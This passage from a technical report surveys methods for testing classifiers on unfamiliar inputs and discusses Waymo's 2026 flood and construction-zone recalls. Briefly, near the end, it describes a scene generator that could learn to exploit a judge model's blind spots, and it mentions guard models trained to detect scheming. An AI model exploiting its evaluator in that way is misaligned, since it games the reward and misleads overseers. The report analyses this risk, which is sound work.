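$F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to label $c$. The first two terms lower this probability for one network, $j$, while the other networks keep the label. The last term activates a neuron $n$ that earlier tests left inactive, so that the tests cover more of what the network has learned. The program may change the lighting or add patches that imitate dirt on the lens, but it may not change the scene arbitrarily.

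In one example, a network steered left on a road image but right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. Pei and colleagues also labeled new training images with the answer most networks gave. Adding 100 of these images to a training set of 60,000 handwritten digits improved accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points more than adding random or adversarial ones.

Disagreement between networks proves that at least one is wrong, but not which one. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) calls this a main weakness. A majority vote gives the correct answer only if most of the networks are right. Pei and colleagues recognise that their method cannot detect a mistake that all the networks make, but they think such a mistake is unlikely when different teams have built the networks.

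If the networks share a label set, though, they will all mislabel an input that has no label in that set. Three road classifiers might label the wave "car", "car" and "clear road". The majority vote would be "car", and the program would add the wave to the training data as a car.

Testers can also check a single model against itself with metamorphic testing, which uses relations that must hold between the model's outputs on related inputs. If a car steers 10 degrees left on a road image, it should steer about 10 degrees right on the mirror image. If it steers 4 degrees right instead, it is wrong on at least one of the images, and testers can detect this without knowing the correct angle. The test misses errors that satisfy the relation. For example, a car that drives straight at the wave passes if it also drives straight at the wave in the mirror image.

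### Language models as labellers

Language models can label generated inputs far faster than people can, and developers already use them to grade tests, filter training text and score other models' behaviour. There is little direct evidence of how well they label synthetic outliers. There is reason for caution, because about half of the news items generated for CoNAL's new classes belonged to known ones.

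Asking a second model to confirm each label helps less than it seems to. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often two models accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a false claim with probability

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

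Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% would both be wrong on 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to 2.5%.

The study covered 15 open models on five collections of claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, after adjusting for some models' tendency to answer yes. Choosing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors but had little effect on how many errors the models shared. The claims were fixed and had known answers, and Gorbett and colleagues think errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another generated.

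Earlier studies also found shared errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 language models tested got the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 models picked the same wrong answer, though the models did not usually all agree on one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong, so better labellers may not be more independent.

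Gorbett and colleagues also tried a relation check, which pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both has contradicted itself. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The check catches those 6. In the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That model's answers are consistent, so the check can't distinguish them from correct answers. Across the experiments, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers.

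A detector trained on the models' internal activations could find some of the remaining errors. Its AUROC was 0.82 on claims from its training collections but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new collections. It was therefore much less useful on unfamiliar material, where an engineer would most need it.

### Inputs that people cannot label

People usually supply labels when nothing else can, but a generator can produce inputs that people can't label either. In 1992, Kevin Lang and Eric Baum tried to train a network on handwritten digits with an algorithm that constructed its own images and asked people to label them. The attempt failed because people couldn't label the images reliably. A typical image was a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7.

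The algorithm produces such a blur because the most efficient way to find where 5 ends and 7 begins is to ask about a point halfway between them, then halfway along the remaining stretch, and so on. Each answer narrows down the boundary, but each image is harder to read than the last. Methods that place synthetic outliers close to the known classes run the same risk if they rely on people to check the results.

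*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) evaluates five programs that alter or generate images of handwritten digits, house numbers and ImageNet subjects to make a classifier fail. Two automated checkers and 220 people judged whether the images still belonged to the intended kind. The checkers accepted 84% of the images, and their verdicts matched people's 78% of the time.

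Even a readable image could have the wrong label. Each program started from a known label, such as "5", and kept it on the assumption that its changes had not made it wrong. The table gives people's judgements of the house-number images, excluding any image on which its two viewers disagreed.

| Program | Readable as a house number | Readable images still showing a 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore (adapted to test one network) | 77% | 79% |
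| DLFuzz | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | 61% | 9% |

On average, only 38% of the readable house numbers kept their label. Sinvad, for example, turned a 5 into a convincing 1. When the classifier answered "1", the program counted the correct answer as a failure, and retraining on the image as a "5" would have taught the classifier to read a 1 as a 5.

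The automated checkers rejected some valid inputs and accepted some invalid ones. They rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's house numbers because the images were black and white, although people could read most of them. They accepted all of Sinvad's ImageNet pictures, while people accepted only 60%. The two people who judged each picture agreed on half of them.

Riccio and Tonella count an image as valid only if a person can confidently give it a label from the classifier's domain. A picture of a car is therefore invalid for an animal classifier, even though anyone can see what it shows. The rule makes sense for testing accuracy on known classes. But if a tester applied it to generated road scenes and the label set had no label for a wave, the tester would discard the tsunami along with the unreadable images.

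## Does training on generated inputs help with events nobody generated?

Suppose a company generates thousands of pictures of flooded streets, gives each one a sensible target and trains its cars on them. The cars may handle a real flood better, but that doesn't tell us whether they would also handle a landslide better if nobody had generated pictures of one.

Let $u$ be the distribution of unfamiliar examples in training, whether generated or photographed, and let $q$ be the distribution of unfamiliar inputs that appear later. If researchers draw both sets of inputs from the same source, a good score supports only the claim about floods. They need a test in which $q$ differs from $u$ to learn anything about landslides.

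A simple inequality shows how the two are connected. A trained detector accepts some region $A$ of the possible inputs as familiar, so it misses a share $u(A)$ of the training outliers and a share $q(A)$ of the later ones. Then

$$q(A) \le u(A) + d(u,q), \qquad d(u,q) = \max_{A'} |u(A') - q(A')|$$

where the maximum covers every region that the detector could have learned to accept. If the detector misses 2% of the training outliers and $d$ is 0.05, it misses at most 7% of the new ones. If $d$ is 0.9, it could miss up to 92%. It may do much better than that, but the training result gives no assurance of it.

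In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) reach a similar conclusion from a theoretical analysis of their own method. Training on outliers helps with unseen ones as long as the rules the classifier can learn give similar results on both distributions. Nobody can measure that similarity for an event that hasn't happened yet.

### Outlier exposure and the choice of outliers

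Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, adds a second term to the classifier's ordinary training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{known}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim u}\big[\ell_{\text{even}}(x')\big]$$

The first term is smaller when the classifier gives the correct label of a familiar example a higher probability. The second averages the even-spread penalty $\ell_{\text{even}}$ from the previous section over the outliers, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Suppose a classifier with four labels sees a photograph of a car and gives "car" a probability of 0.9, so the first term is 0.11. For an outlier, it gives the four labels probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the penalty is 1.95. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the total is 1.08. Making the outlier's probabilities equal would reduce the total to 0.80 without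 changing the answer for the car.

Many outliers soon become easy and teach the classifier very little. The team behind *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection* later proposed ATOM (adversarial training with informative outlier mining), which looks for the ones that still cause trouble. ATOM uses an extra "none of these" class instead of an even spread. In each round of training, the program draws $N$ pictures from a large outlier collection and sorts them by the probability that the current classifier gives to the extra class, lowest first. It then trains on $n$ of them:

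$$O = \{x_{(i)} : qN < i \le qN + n\}$$

Here $q$ is the fraction of pictures the program skips, starting with the hardest, not the distribution above. Suppose there are eight pictures, with probabilities of 0.02, 0.10, 0.35, 0.60, 0.85, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999 for the extra class. With $n = 2$ and $q = 0$, the program trains on the first two. With $q = 0.25$, it skips those and trains on the next two. Skipping can be sensible because a picture that the classifier is almost sure shows a car may be one that somebody forgot to remove from the collection. The picture at 0.999 would add only 0.001 to the penalty, compared with 1.05 for the one at 0.35.

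ATOM also alters each chosen picture slightly, in whatever way most reduces the probability of the extra class, and trains on the altered version:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\in O}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} -\log p_{\text{none}}(x'+\delta)\Big]$$

The alteration $\delta$ may change each colour value by at most $\epsilon$. Chen and colleagues had shown why training on altered outliers might be needed. Changing each colour value in the test images by no more than one step out of 255, which a person would not have noticed, raised the false positive rate of a classifier trained with outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 by as much as 95.5%. Their earlier method, ALOE, also trains on altered outliers, as well as on altered familiar images.

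This attack shows that a classifier trained on outliers may have learned to reject only a little of the space around them, though it doesn't model natural surprises, which don't involve pixels adjusted to deceive a detector. ATOM can use the hard pictures in its collection to tighten the boundary around the known classes, but mining the collection more carefully won't produce a landslide if it contains no landslides or anything similar.

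### What outlier exposure gained and lost

Li and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure. The outliers came from TIN-597, and each training batch contained twice as many outliers as CIFAR-10 images. The tests for unfamiliar objects and scenes used six other image collections: CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and places.

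Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the test sets. This is evidence of some transfer, and it comes from critics of the method. The evidence is weakest for Tiny ImageNet, because that test set and the outlier set, TIN-597, both come from the larger ImageNet collection. Detection did not improve on handwritten digits, and Li and colleagues think this is because digits differ so much from the natural photographs in the outlier set.

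The exposed network's accuracy also fell on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and it fell by more than 10% on images of the same classes that came from other collections or had added blur, noise, fog or similar damage. The training had made the network less confident on a large and varied set of pictures, and this evidently made it somewhat less confident on altered pictures of the classes it had learned.

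For a driverless car, this trade-off could be a bad one. Suppose that out of 10,000 road scenes, 1,000 are foggy and three contain something with no label. If accuracy in fog drops by ten percentage points, the car makes 100 more mistakes, while better detection can catch at most three more of the scenes with no label. Those three may be far more dangerous, though, so comparing the counts isn't enough. Li and colleagues argue that designers should decide whether they want a classifier to classify altered inputs correctly or to flag them, since training for one can work against the other.

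### An "unseen" class made of cups and skyscrapers

Li and colleagues also tested an extra class for "unseen" inputs in a deliberately small experiment. They trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as the "unseen" examples, and then tested it on the other 96 classes.

The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class. It did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes than to cups or skyscrapers. Li and colleagues conclude that the extra class works only when the training outliers are very similar to the test outliers.

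This failure can occur with only two features. If the familiar examples lie near (0, 0) and the training outliers near (5, 0), a network can separate them perfectly with the rule "flag anything whose first feature exceeds 2.5". That rule flags a new event at (6, 3) but accepts one at (0, 5), even though the latter is as far from the familiar examples as the training outliers are. The network didn't learn to use the second feature because the first was enough to separate the training examples.

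The experiment used only two outlier classes, and a broader collection would probably have included an animal. The team also measured similarity between classes by using BERT, a language model, to compare their names rather than their pictures. That could be misleading for "mouse", which is an animal in CIFAR-100 but is also a word associated with "keyboard".

Li and colleagues accept that an "anything else" class is the most natural repair for a classifier with a fixed label set, but they object that the examples in that class have to represent the inputs the system will meet later. They say this is unrealistic in driving, for example, because the unfamiliar things are different each time.

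### The strongest results for transfer

Several experiments from earlier sections trained on one kind of unfamiliar example and tested on another, and some gains were very large. The table gives FPR95, so lower is better.

| Experiment | Known data | Unfamiliar examples in training | Unfamiliar examples in the test | Without them | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rashid and colleagues, plain "none" class | CIFAR-10 | 300,000 miscellaneous images | Realistic images outside CIFAR-10 | 51.1% | 5.7% |
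| Liao and colleagues (BOOD) | CIFAR-100 | Pictures generated from the known classes | Mostly scenes, textures and house numbers | 80.2% | 10.7% |
| Abbas and colleagues | Online comments | Generated maths problems and statements about minority groups | Python problems | 80.8% | 0% |

These results show that training on outliers can help with inputs that aren't copies of those outliers. Nobody directed BOOD's generator to produce house numbers or textures, and the text classifier in the last row had not trained on any Python problems.

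It is less clear how different the test examples were from the training ones. A collection of 300,000 miscellaneous images contains many kinds of object, perhaps including some of those in the test. Maths problems and Python problems are both exercises, and both are easy to tell from online comments, so a classifier that had learned to recognise either comments or exercises would pass that test.

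Training on generated inputs helped less when the unfamiliar examples resembled the known data. When Hein and colleagues trained classifiers on noise, confidence fell on house numbers but not on CIFAR-100 objects. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six new kinds of misbehaviour and tested them on a seventh. The guards caught most cases when the seventh kind was scheming, but almost none when it was insecure code. Detecting insecure code required a distinction that none of the other kinds did.

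Transfer seems to depend more on whether the features that reveal an event were also useful for detecting the training outliers than on how strange the event is. An engineer can sometimes guess this in advance. A car trained to avoid generated boulders might well avoid a fallen wardrobe, because both are large solid objects in the lane. The same training is much less likely to teach the car that shallow-looking water can carry it away.

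### How tuning on the test inflates scores

A method may appear to transfer when its developers have used the test outliers to choose its settings. Suppose they try 20 settings. Each has an average AUROC of 0.80 over all kinds of novelty, but its score varies from one kind to another with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the developers test all 20 on textures and report the best score, they can expect it to be about 0.86. They should expect the same setting to score 0.80 on an unrelated kind of novelty.

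Tuning can also make a detector worse at other kinds of novelty, as happened when Li and colleagues selected features using ImageNet-OOD. Developers of published detectors rarely select features so openly. But they still have to choose the number of training rounds, the strength of a penalty or the distance to push a feature, and it is tempting to use real unfamiliar images to make those choices.

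BOOD's figure in the table may be partly inflated in this way, since Liao and colleagues used real unfamiliar images to compare different numbers of extra steps. Such choices can matter a great deal. Two of the street-scene monitors Keser and colleagues built used the same features, but one missed about three times as many real obstacles as the other.

A cleaner method is to tune a detector on one kind of outlier and test it on another. Kong and Ramanan did this in one experiment with OpenGAN and got good results, though OpenGAN did much worse on unlisted objects in street scenes. Chen and colleagues mention an easier option for ODIN, a detector that rescales the logits and slightly alters each input. Engineers can choose its constants using random noise. These settings may not be the best, but the score will be a fair estimate of what an engineer could have achieved without knowing the outliers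 in advance.

### The San Antonio flood

Driverless cars meet events that no researcher has selected for a benchmark. One such event led Waymo to recall its driving software in 2026. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", according to Waymo's report, published by the US road-safety regulator (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

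Waymo did not name the city in the filing, but TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* places the event in San Antonio, Texas, and reports that the water swept the car into a creek. Electrek's *Waymo recalls 3791 robotaxis* (2026) reports that it was the second such event there within two weeks, though Waymo's chronology for the regulator lists only one.

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. On faster roads, the software might slow the car but not stop it when it detected a potentially impassable flooded lane. On the day of the flood, Waymo introduced an interim remedy that used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive. These restrictions keep a car away from likely floods but do not change how it responds to one.

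Waymo left the cause field on the form blank. In a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, the company said only that it had "identified an area of improvement" related to impassable flooded lanes on higher-speed roads. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* reports that Waymo had reviewed flooded-road scenarios and was working on more software safeguards.

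The final remedy was still under development on 11 May, according to *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to Waymo from the regulator, NHTSA. In the letter, NHTSA required Waymo to describe the remedy in an amended report.

By Waymo's account, the car detected the water and recognised that it might be impassable, so a missing concept doesn't explain this failure. Something went wrong between detecting the water and choosing what to do. Waymo could also already generate floods. In February, two months earlier, it had published a simulated flooded cul-de-sac made with its World Model.

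The software may have weighed the danger of the water against the danger of stopping. If it rated the harm from stopping in a fast lane at 10, because another vehicle might hit the car from behind, and the harm from driving into deep water at 100, it would drive on unless the chance of deep water exceeded 10%. A car that put the chance at 8% would detect the hazard, slow down as a precaution and still drive in. The recall's limitation to faster roads would fit this explanation, but Waymo has not said that its software works this way.

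If the explanation is right, more pictures labelled "flood" would not have helped much. The car would have needed a better estimate of the water's depth or a different penalty for being wrong. Training on generated floods could still help if each one were labelled with the correct action. Waymo has not said publicly whether it used generated floods to train or test this software, so the incident is not evidence that such training fails.

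The San Antonio failure also provides little evidence about events nobody generated, because the system's makers could have simulated a flood. Floods are a well-known hazard, and engineers can request a simulated one in a sentence.

### Floods after the interim remedy

A month later, on 20 May, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. Waymo uses National Weather Service alerts to decide where its cars may operate, but TTNews reports that this car reached the water before the service issued any alert about possible flash flooding. By the next day, Waymo had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Service in San Antonio had been on hold since late April.

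Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, called the pause responsible in the short term but said that a robotaxi service must eventually work in bad weather. He expected Waymo to need more simulation and training, as well as more real data, which "probably means a lot of driving, or supervised manual driving". This is a practical argument against relying on generated floods alone, because engineers could use data from real floods to find errors in their simulations.

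Waymo suspended its Bay Area service on 18 November during heavy rain in San Francisco (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes several cars that could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. The pause began at about 11 a.m., according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* in The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents that draws on press reports. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand.

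Unlike the car in San Antonio, one of the Waymos stopped in front of the floodwater. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that water was spouting from manhole covers and had flooded two lanes, and that the stopped car blocked one of the few lanes other drivers could still use.

The car on Oak Street may have stopped under rules that already applied to city streets, not because new software had made it more cautious. The April defect concerned faster roads. The same storm disabled another Waymo at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. The two cases show that a single instruction such as "stop for water" is not enough, since the best response depends on the depth of the water, the road and the traffic behind the car.

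ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped service before the next storm, from 4 a.m. on 23 November, citing severe storm forecasts, unusually high tides and public safety advisories. Pausing service protects the cars and their passengers from a flood without training the software to handle one. It works only if somebody forecasts the danger in time, which did not happen with the Atlanta flood.

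### A construction-zone fix and later failures

Waymo gave more detail about the causes of another recall, over freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed the failures to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

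This time Waymo had a software remedy, an update that improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June, and every car capable of driverless operation had it by 29 June.

Waymo had similar trouble in November, when California temporarily barred its driverless cars from freeways after several incidents. ABC News reported that three cars entered an active freeway construction zone in one incident, and that a car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles forming a blockade in another. Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

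This is a reason for caution even about the more modest claim that training on an event prepares a system for similar ones. Engineers had seen the failures, identified the causes and changed the software, but cars still entered a construction zone a few months later. The June update may have prevented many other incidents, but estimating its effect would require knowing how many closed lanes the cars encountered before and after it, and how many they handled correctly.

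### How often does simulation find a fault first?

In its February announcement, Waymo said its cars had driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads and billions of miles in virtual worlds. It also said that simulating rare events prepares the cars for them before they meet them in reality. The company wrote in *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) that it evaluates its driving software in large-scale simulations.

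Neither publication gives the number of faults that simulation found before deployment. The number of virtual miles is a poor substitute, because a billion miles of ordinary traffic may contain no deep water at all. A more useful figure would be

$$\text{share found first} = \frac{F_{\text{sim}}}{F_{\text{sim}} + F_{\text{road}}}$$

where $F_{\text{sim}}$ counts the faults that engineers found in simulation before release and $F_{\text{road}}$ counts those that appeared only on the road. If simulation found 90 faults and the road revealed ten more, the share would be 90%. If the next winter revealed another five, it would fall to 86%. The figure is always provisional, because it leaves out faults that no car has yet had occasion to show.

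The public record doesn't show why testing failed to reveal the San Antonio fault before the cars were used on public roads. Engineers may never have simulated deep water on a 40 mph road. Or they may have simulated it with water that looked more obviously impassable than the real flood, in which case the simulated car would have stopped.

A company could test whether training on generated events helps with other kinds by keeping a dated list of the kinds its engineers had generated before each software release. It could then compare how often its cars failed on listed and unlisted kinds. The unlisted group would be small, and someone would have to decide borderline cases, such as whether a burst water main counts as a flood. But the list would be fixed before the events occurred, so the engineers couldn't tune the software on the unlisted events used to test it.

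## Can automatic generation ever cover the events that matter?

People who disagree about automatic generation often have claims of different strength in mind, and an argument for a weaker claim may not support a stronger one. The weakest claim is that a program can generate some inputs unlike a classifier's training examples, which Dream-OOD, GOOD and even a random-number generator do. A stronger claim is that a program can generate a particular event that its engineers did not foresee, such as a tsunami when nobody at the company had thought of one. The strongest is that a program can guarantee that its output includes every kind of event that could do serious harm.

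### Will people think of everything first?

In *How would a robocar handle an oncoming tsunami?*, Templeton argues that developers will simulate every event that people have recorded or can think of, and that very few events fall outside both groups. He concludes that it will be possible but very improbable for the software to face an event it has never encountered and handle it wrongly. The events he would simulate include earthquakes, oncoming tanks, alien invasions and James Bond car chases. He accepts that developers will start with the most likely scenarios and reach the strange ones later. In reply to a reader, he added that all the major forms of disaster are already known.

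The tsunami itself supports him, since somebody filmed it and people then discussed what a car should do. But even if each unlisted event is improbable, it may not be improbable that some of them will happen. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of dangerous event that nobody has listed, and each happens once in 10 billion miles. Together they happen once in a million miles, so a fleet that drives 200 million miles would meet about 200.

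Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares this to learning the payouts of the Powerball lottery from a million tickets. The odds of winning the grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so the sample has only a 0.3% chance of containing a grand-prize ticket. Someone who knew only the sample would probably leave out the grand prize, which is the most important outcome.

A company could use its own records to test whether the remainder is shrinking. A standard method, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, estimates the chance that the next event will be a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. If a company has logged 1,000 strange events and 300 of them are the only one of their kind, that chance is roughly 30%. The estimate depends on how finely the company divides events into kinds, but if Templeton is right, it should fall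 steadily as the records grow.

His argument is good reason to expect engineers to simulate famous disasters, but it doesn't show that the remaining events are collectively rare. Simulating an event also doesn't ensure that a car can handle it, as the San Antonio flood showed.

### Are new events just new combinations?

A tsunami on a road consists of water, a street, vehicles and movement, all of which appear in the training data of a large generative model. If every new event consists of familiar parts, and a generator can combine familiar parts in any way, then it can generate any new event.

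The first premise is plausible for many events. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) suggests that large models may have learned so many basic concepts that many new cases are closer to unseen combinations than to unseen concepts. Koopman gives an example from driving in which the right action depends on whether a stop sign's pole is fixed in the ground. Any good training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a person rests a hand on a fixed pole, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

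One objection is that there are too many combinations to generate. Suppose an engineer describes road scenes with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as night, rain, standing water and parked cars. These attributes allow $2^{40}$ scenes, or about 1.1 trillion. A simulator that ran a thousand scenes a second would need about 35 years to run them all.

The engineer may not need them all. Many failures depend on just two attributes, such as standing water at night, and one scene tests many pairs at once. With four attributes there are 16 possible scenes, but these five cover every pair of values:

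| Scene | Night | Rain | Standing water | Parked cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Any two columns contain all four possibilities: both attributes, neither, and each one without the other. Mathematicians call such a table a covering array. *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* describes how to build one for pairs of yes-or-no attributes. With $N$ scenes, the largest number of attributes is

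$$k = \binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2 \rceil}$$

where the brackets around $N/2$ mean rounding up. Eight scenes can handle 35 attributes and nine can handle 56, so 40 attributes need nine scenes.

Nine scenes are enough. The first scene has "no" for every attribute. Each attribute then gets "yes" in five of the other eight scenes, with a different set of five for each attribute. Any two sets of five scenes out of eight must overlap, so at least one scene has both attributes. Since the sets are the same size but not identical, each attribute also appears in at least one scene without the other.

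Nine scenes are not enough for failures that need six attributes at once. Any six attributes have 64 combinations of values, and nine scenes can show at most nine of them. Counting every choice of six attributes from the 40, there are about 246 million combinations to cover. But a scene chosen by 40 coin flips has a 1 in 64 chance of containing any given one. After 2,000 such scenes, the expected number still missing is

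$$246{,}000{,}000 \times \left(\tfrac{63}{64}\right)^{2000} \approx 0.000005$$

So two thousand random scenes would almost certainly include every combination of six. Covering combinations is much easier than it looks from a list of all the scenes.

An attribute missing from the list won't appear in the scenes, whether the engineer generates all 1.1 trillion or only the nine. If the engineer listed standing water but not water moving towards the car, every scene contains still water or none. A new set of nine scenes could cover all 41 attributes, but only if the engineer thinks to add the missing one. A listed attribute can also be too broad to capture an important difference, since "standing water" could mean a puddle or a metre of water.

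### How well do generative models combine parts?

The argument's second premise was that a generator can combine familiar parts in any way. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* by training image generators on some combinations and asking for others. In one experiment, the models trained on four of the eight combinations of gender, hair colour and smiling. The training images included unsmiling blonde women and smiling men with black hair, but no unsmiling blond men.

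A diffusion model generated a convincing unsmiling blond man, while MaskGIT, which assembles images from a fixed vocabulary of codes, produced a badly distorted face. Farid and colleagues then changed the components that differed between the two designs one at a time and found that the training objective mattered most. Models trained to predict continuous numbers combined the factors much better than models trained to choose among discrete codes.

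The labels used in training also mattered. In an experiment with simple shapes, the team randomly left out each factor's label 10% of the time. The model then typically failed on new combinations, even when the test request specified every factor. Coarse labels, such as "red" instead of an exact hue, made the results less stable, and labels that were both coarse and incomplete were worst. Captions on the web usually have both faults. "Flooded street", for example, leaves out the depth and speed of the water.

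Moving scenes also have to follow the laws of physics. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video models on a two-dimensional simulation of moving and colliding objects. They found that the models were perfect on cases like those in training, improved with scale on new combinations, and failed on cases outside the training distribution. The models imitated the closest training example instead of learning general rules. Closeness depended most on colour, then size, velocity and shape, in that order. If a real video generator works similarly, it might make a tsunami move like a muddy river of the same colour, even if the river's water moved quite differently.

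A sequence of physical processes is harder still to generate. *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark for video models, found that they generally did worse on scenes involving several physical laws than on scenes involving one. Each process starts from the position and speed that the previous one produced, and the models often failed to carry these over correctly. In a tsunami, water may lift a parked car, carry it down the street and push it into a wall, so an early error would affect everything that followed. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that current video generators capture regularities that correlate with physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws.

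Combining known parts can therefore produce events that nobody specified, which partly supports the claim about particular unforeseen events. A conventional simulator can also apply its programmed physics to every combination. But this approach can't guarantee coverage unless the list of parts is complete and the generator combines them correctly.

### Could a car learn only the features that decide the response?

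A car can escape a tsunami without identifying it as one. The right response may depend on only a few features, such as the size, speed and direction of whatever is approaching and whether the road behind is clear. If engineers generate events with every relevant combination of these features, the car could respond correctly to an event that nobody generated. Templeton's description, "something huge is coming fast", would fit a tsunami, a landslide or a runaway lorry, and retreating makes sense for all three.

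Four features with three levels each have 81 combinations, few enough to simulate many times. It is harder to know which features to include. Koopman describes seeing a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle. He slowed down because something seemed odd, then noticed the dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash he couldn't see. If he had driven between them, he would have snagged the leash and dragged the dog, and perhaps its owner. The size, speed and direction of the person and the dog would not have revealed this danger.

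If two scenes have identical values for the chosen features but need different responses, no rule based on those features can be right about both. Suppose half the scenes with a certain set of values call for retreating and half for stopping. The rule will be wrong about half of them, however many examples engineers generate.

Koopman did not have to identify the leash before slowing down, so a general tendency to be careful when something looks odd can help with many events. But caution would not be enough in front of a tsunami, where a slow or stopped car is in danger.

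This argument seems the strongest of the three in favour, because a car has far fewer possible responses than there are events. Engineers could realistically use this approach to prepare a car for some unforeseen events, provided that those events share their decisive features with generated ones and that the car can recognise those features in an unfamiliar scene.

### Does a generator drift back to ordinary events?

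A generator also has a training distribution. If its training videos show mostly ordinary events, and it generates what is likely given those videos, its output will be mostly ordinary too. Running it longer will mainly produce more ordinary events.

*Dreaming in Distribution* (Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2026) tested video generators on 1,487 clips of real accidents, 114 of them cooking errors. In one clip, a child running along a pavement begins to stumble. Annotators marked the "point of no return" in each clip, when the accident became unavoidable, and the generators had to continue the video from there. Given only the video, they tended to turn the scene back into a routine action. Their continuations came closer to the real accident when they also received a description of what was about to happen.

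Peddi and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" only to mean a departure from routine, and the generators' undisclosed training data may have included similar accidents. This makes the result more worrying for stranger events, since the generators missed even these accidents, which had visibly begun.

The best reply is that engineers can steer a generator towards unlikely events instead of sampling at random, and that the steering can be automated. In this experiment, the descriptions came from a multimodal language model that was given only the video before the point of no return. It identified signs that something was going wrong, then forecast the accident in increasing detail. However, the model had the start of an accident to work from, and predicting a tsunami from a video of a dry street would be harder.

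If an unguided generator produces a certain event once in a billion clips, engineers need to generate about a billion clips to expect one example, and then they need a way to find it among the others. This is a strong objection to random sampling but a much weaker one to a generator that another program guides.

### Is every requested event already anticipated?

Someone has to think of tsunamis before they can request a video of one. If every generated event begins with a request, no generated event can be wholly unforeseen, and even the strongest generators couldn't show people dangers they hadn't already thought of.

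However, a language model can suggest a danger that a car's engineers missed, which is useful even if someone else had already anticipated it.

A search program can go further because it needs a measure of failure rather than a named event. Ding and colleagues' program found dangerous positions for a cyclist without anyone specifying them. In a richer simulator, a similar search might combine ordinary objects in a way that causes a failure nobody had described.

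The search needs a reliable way to judge whether a failure is realistic and serious. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) warns that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model when the helper directly provides its training signal. A generator rewarded for scenes that a judge model rates as realistic and dangerous might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. For example, if the judge tends to overlook objects that appear suddenly, the generator might produce a lorry that appears from nowhere.

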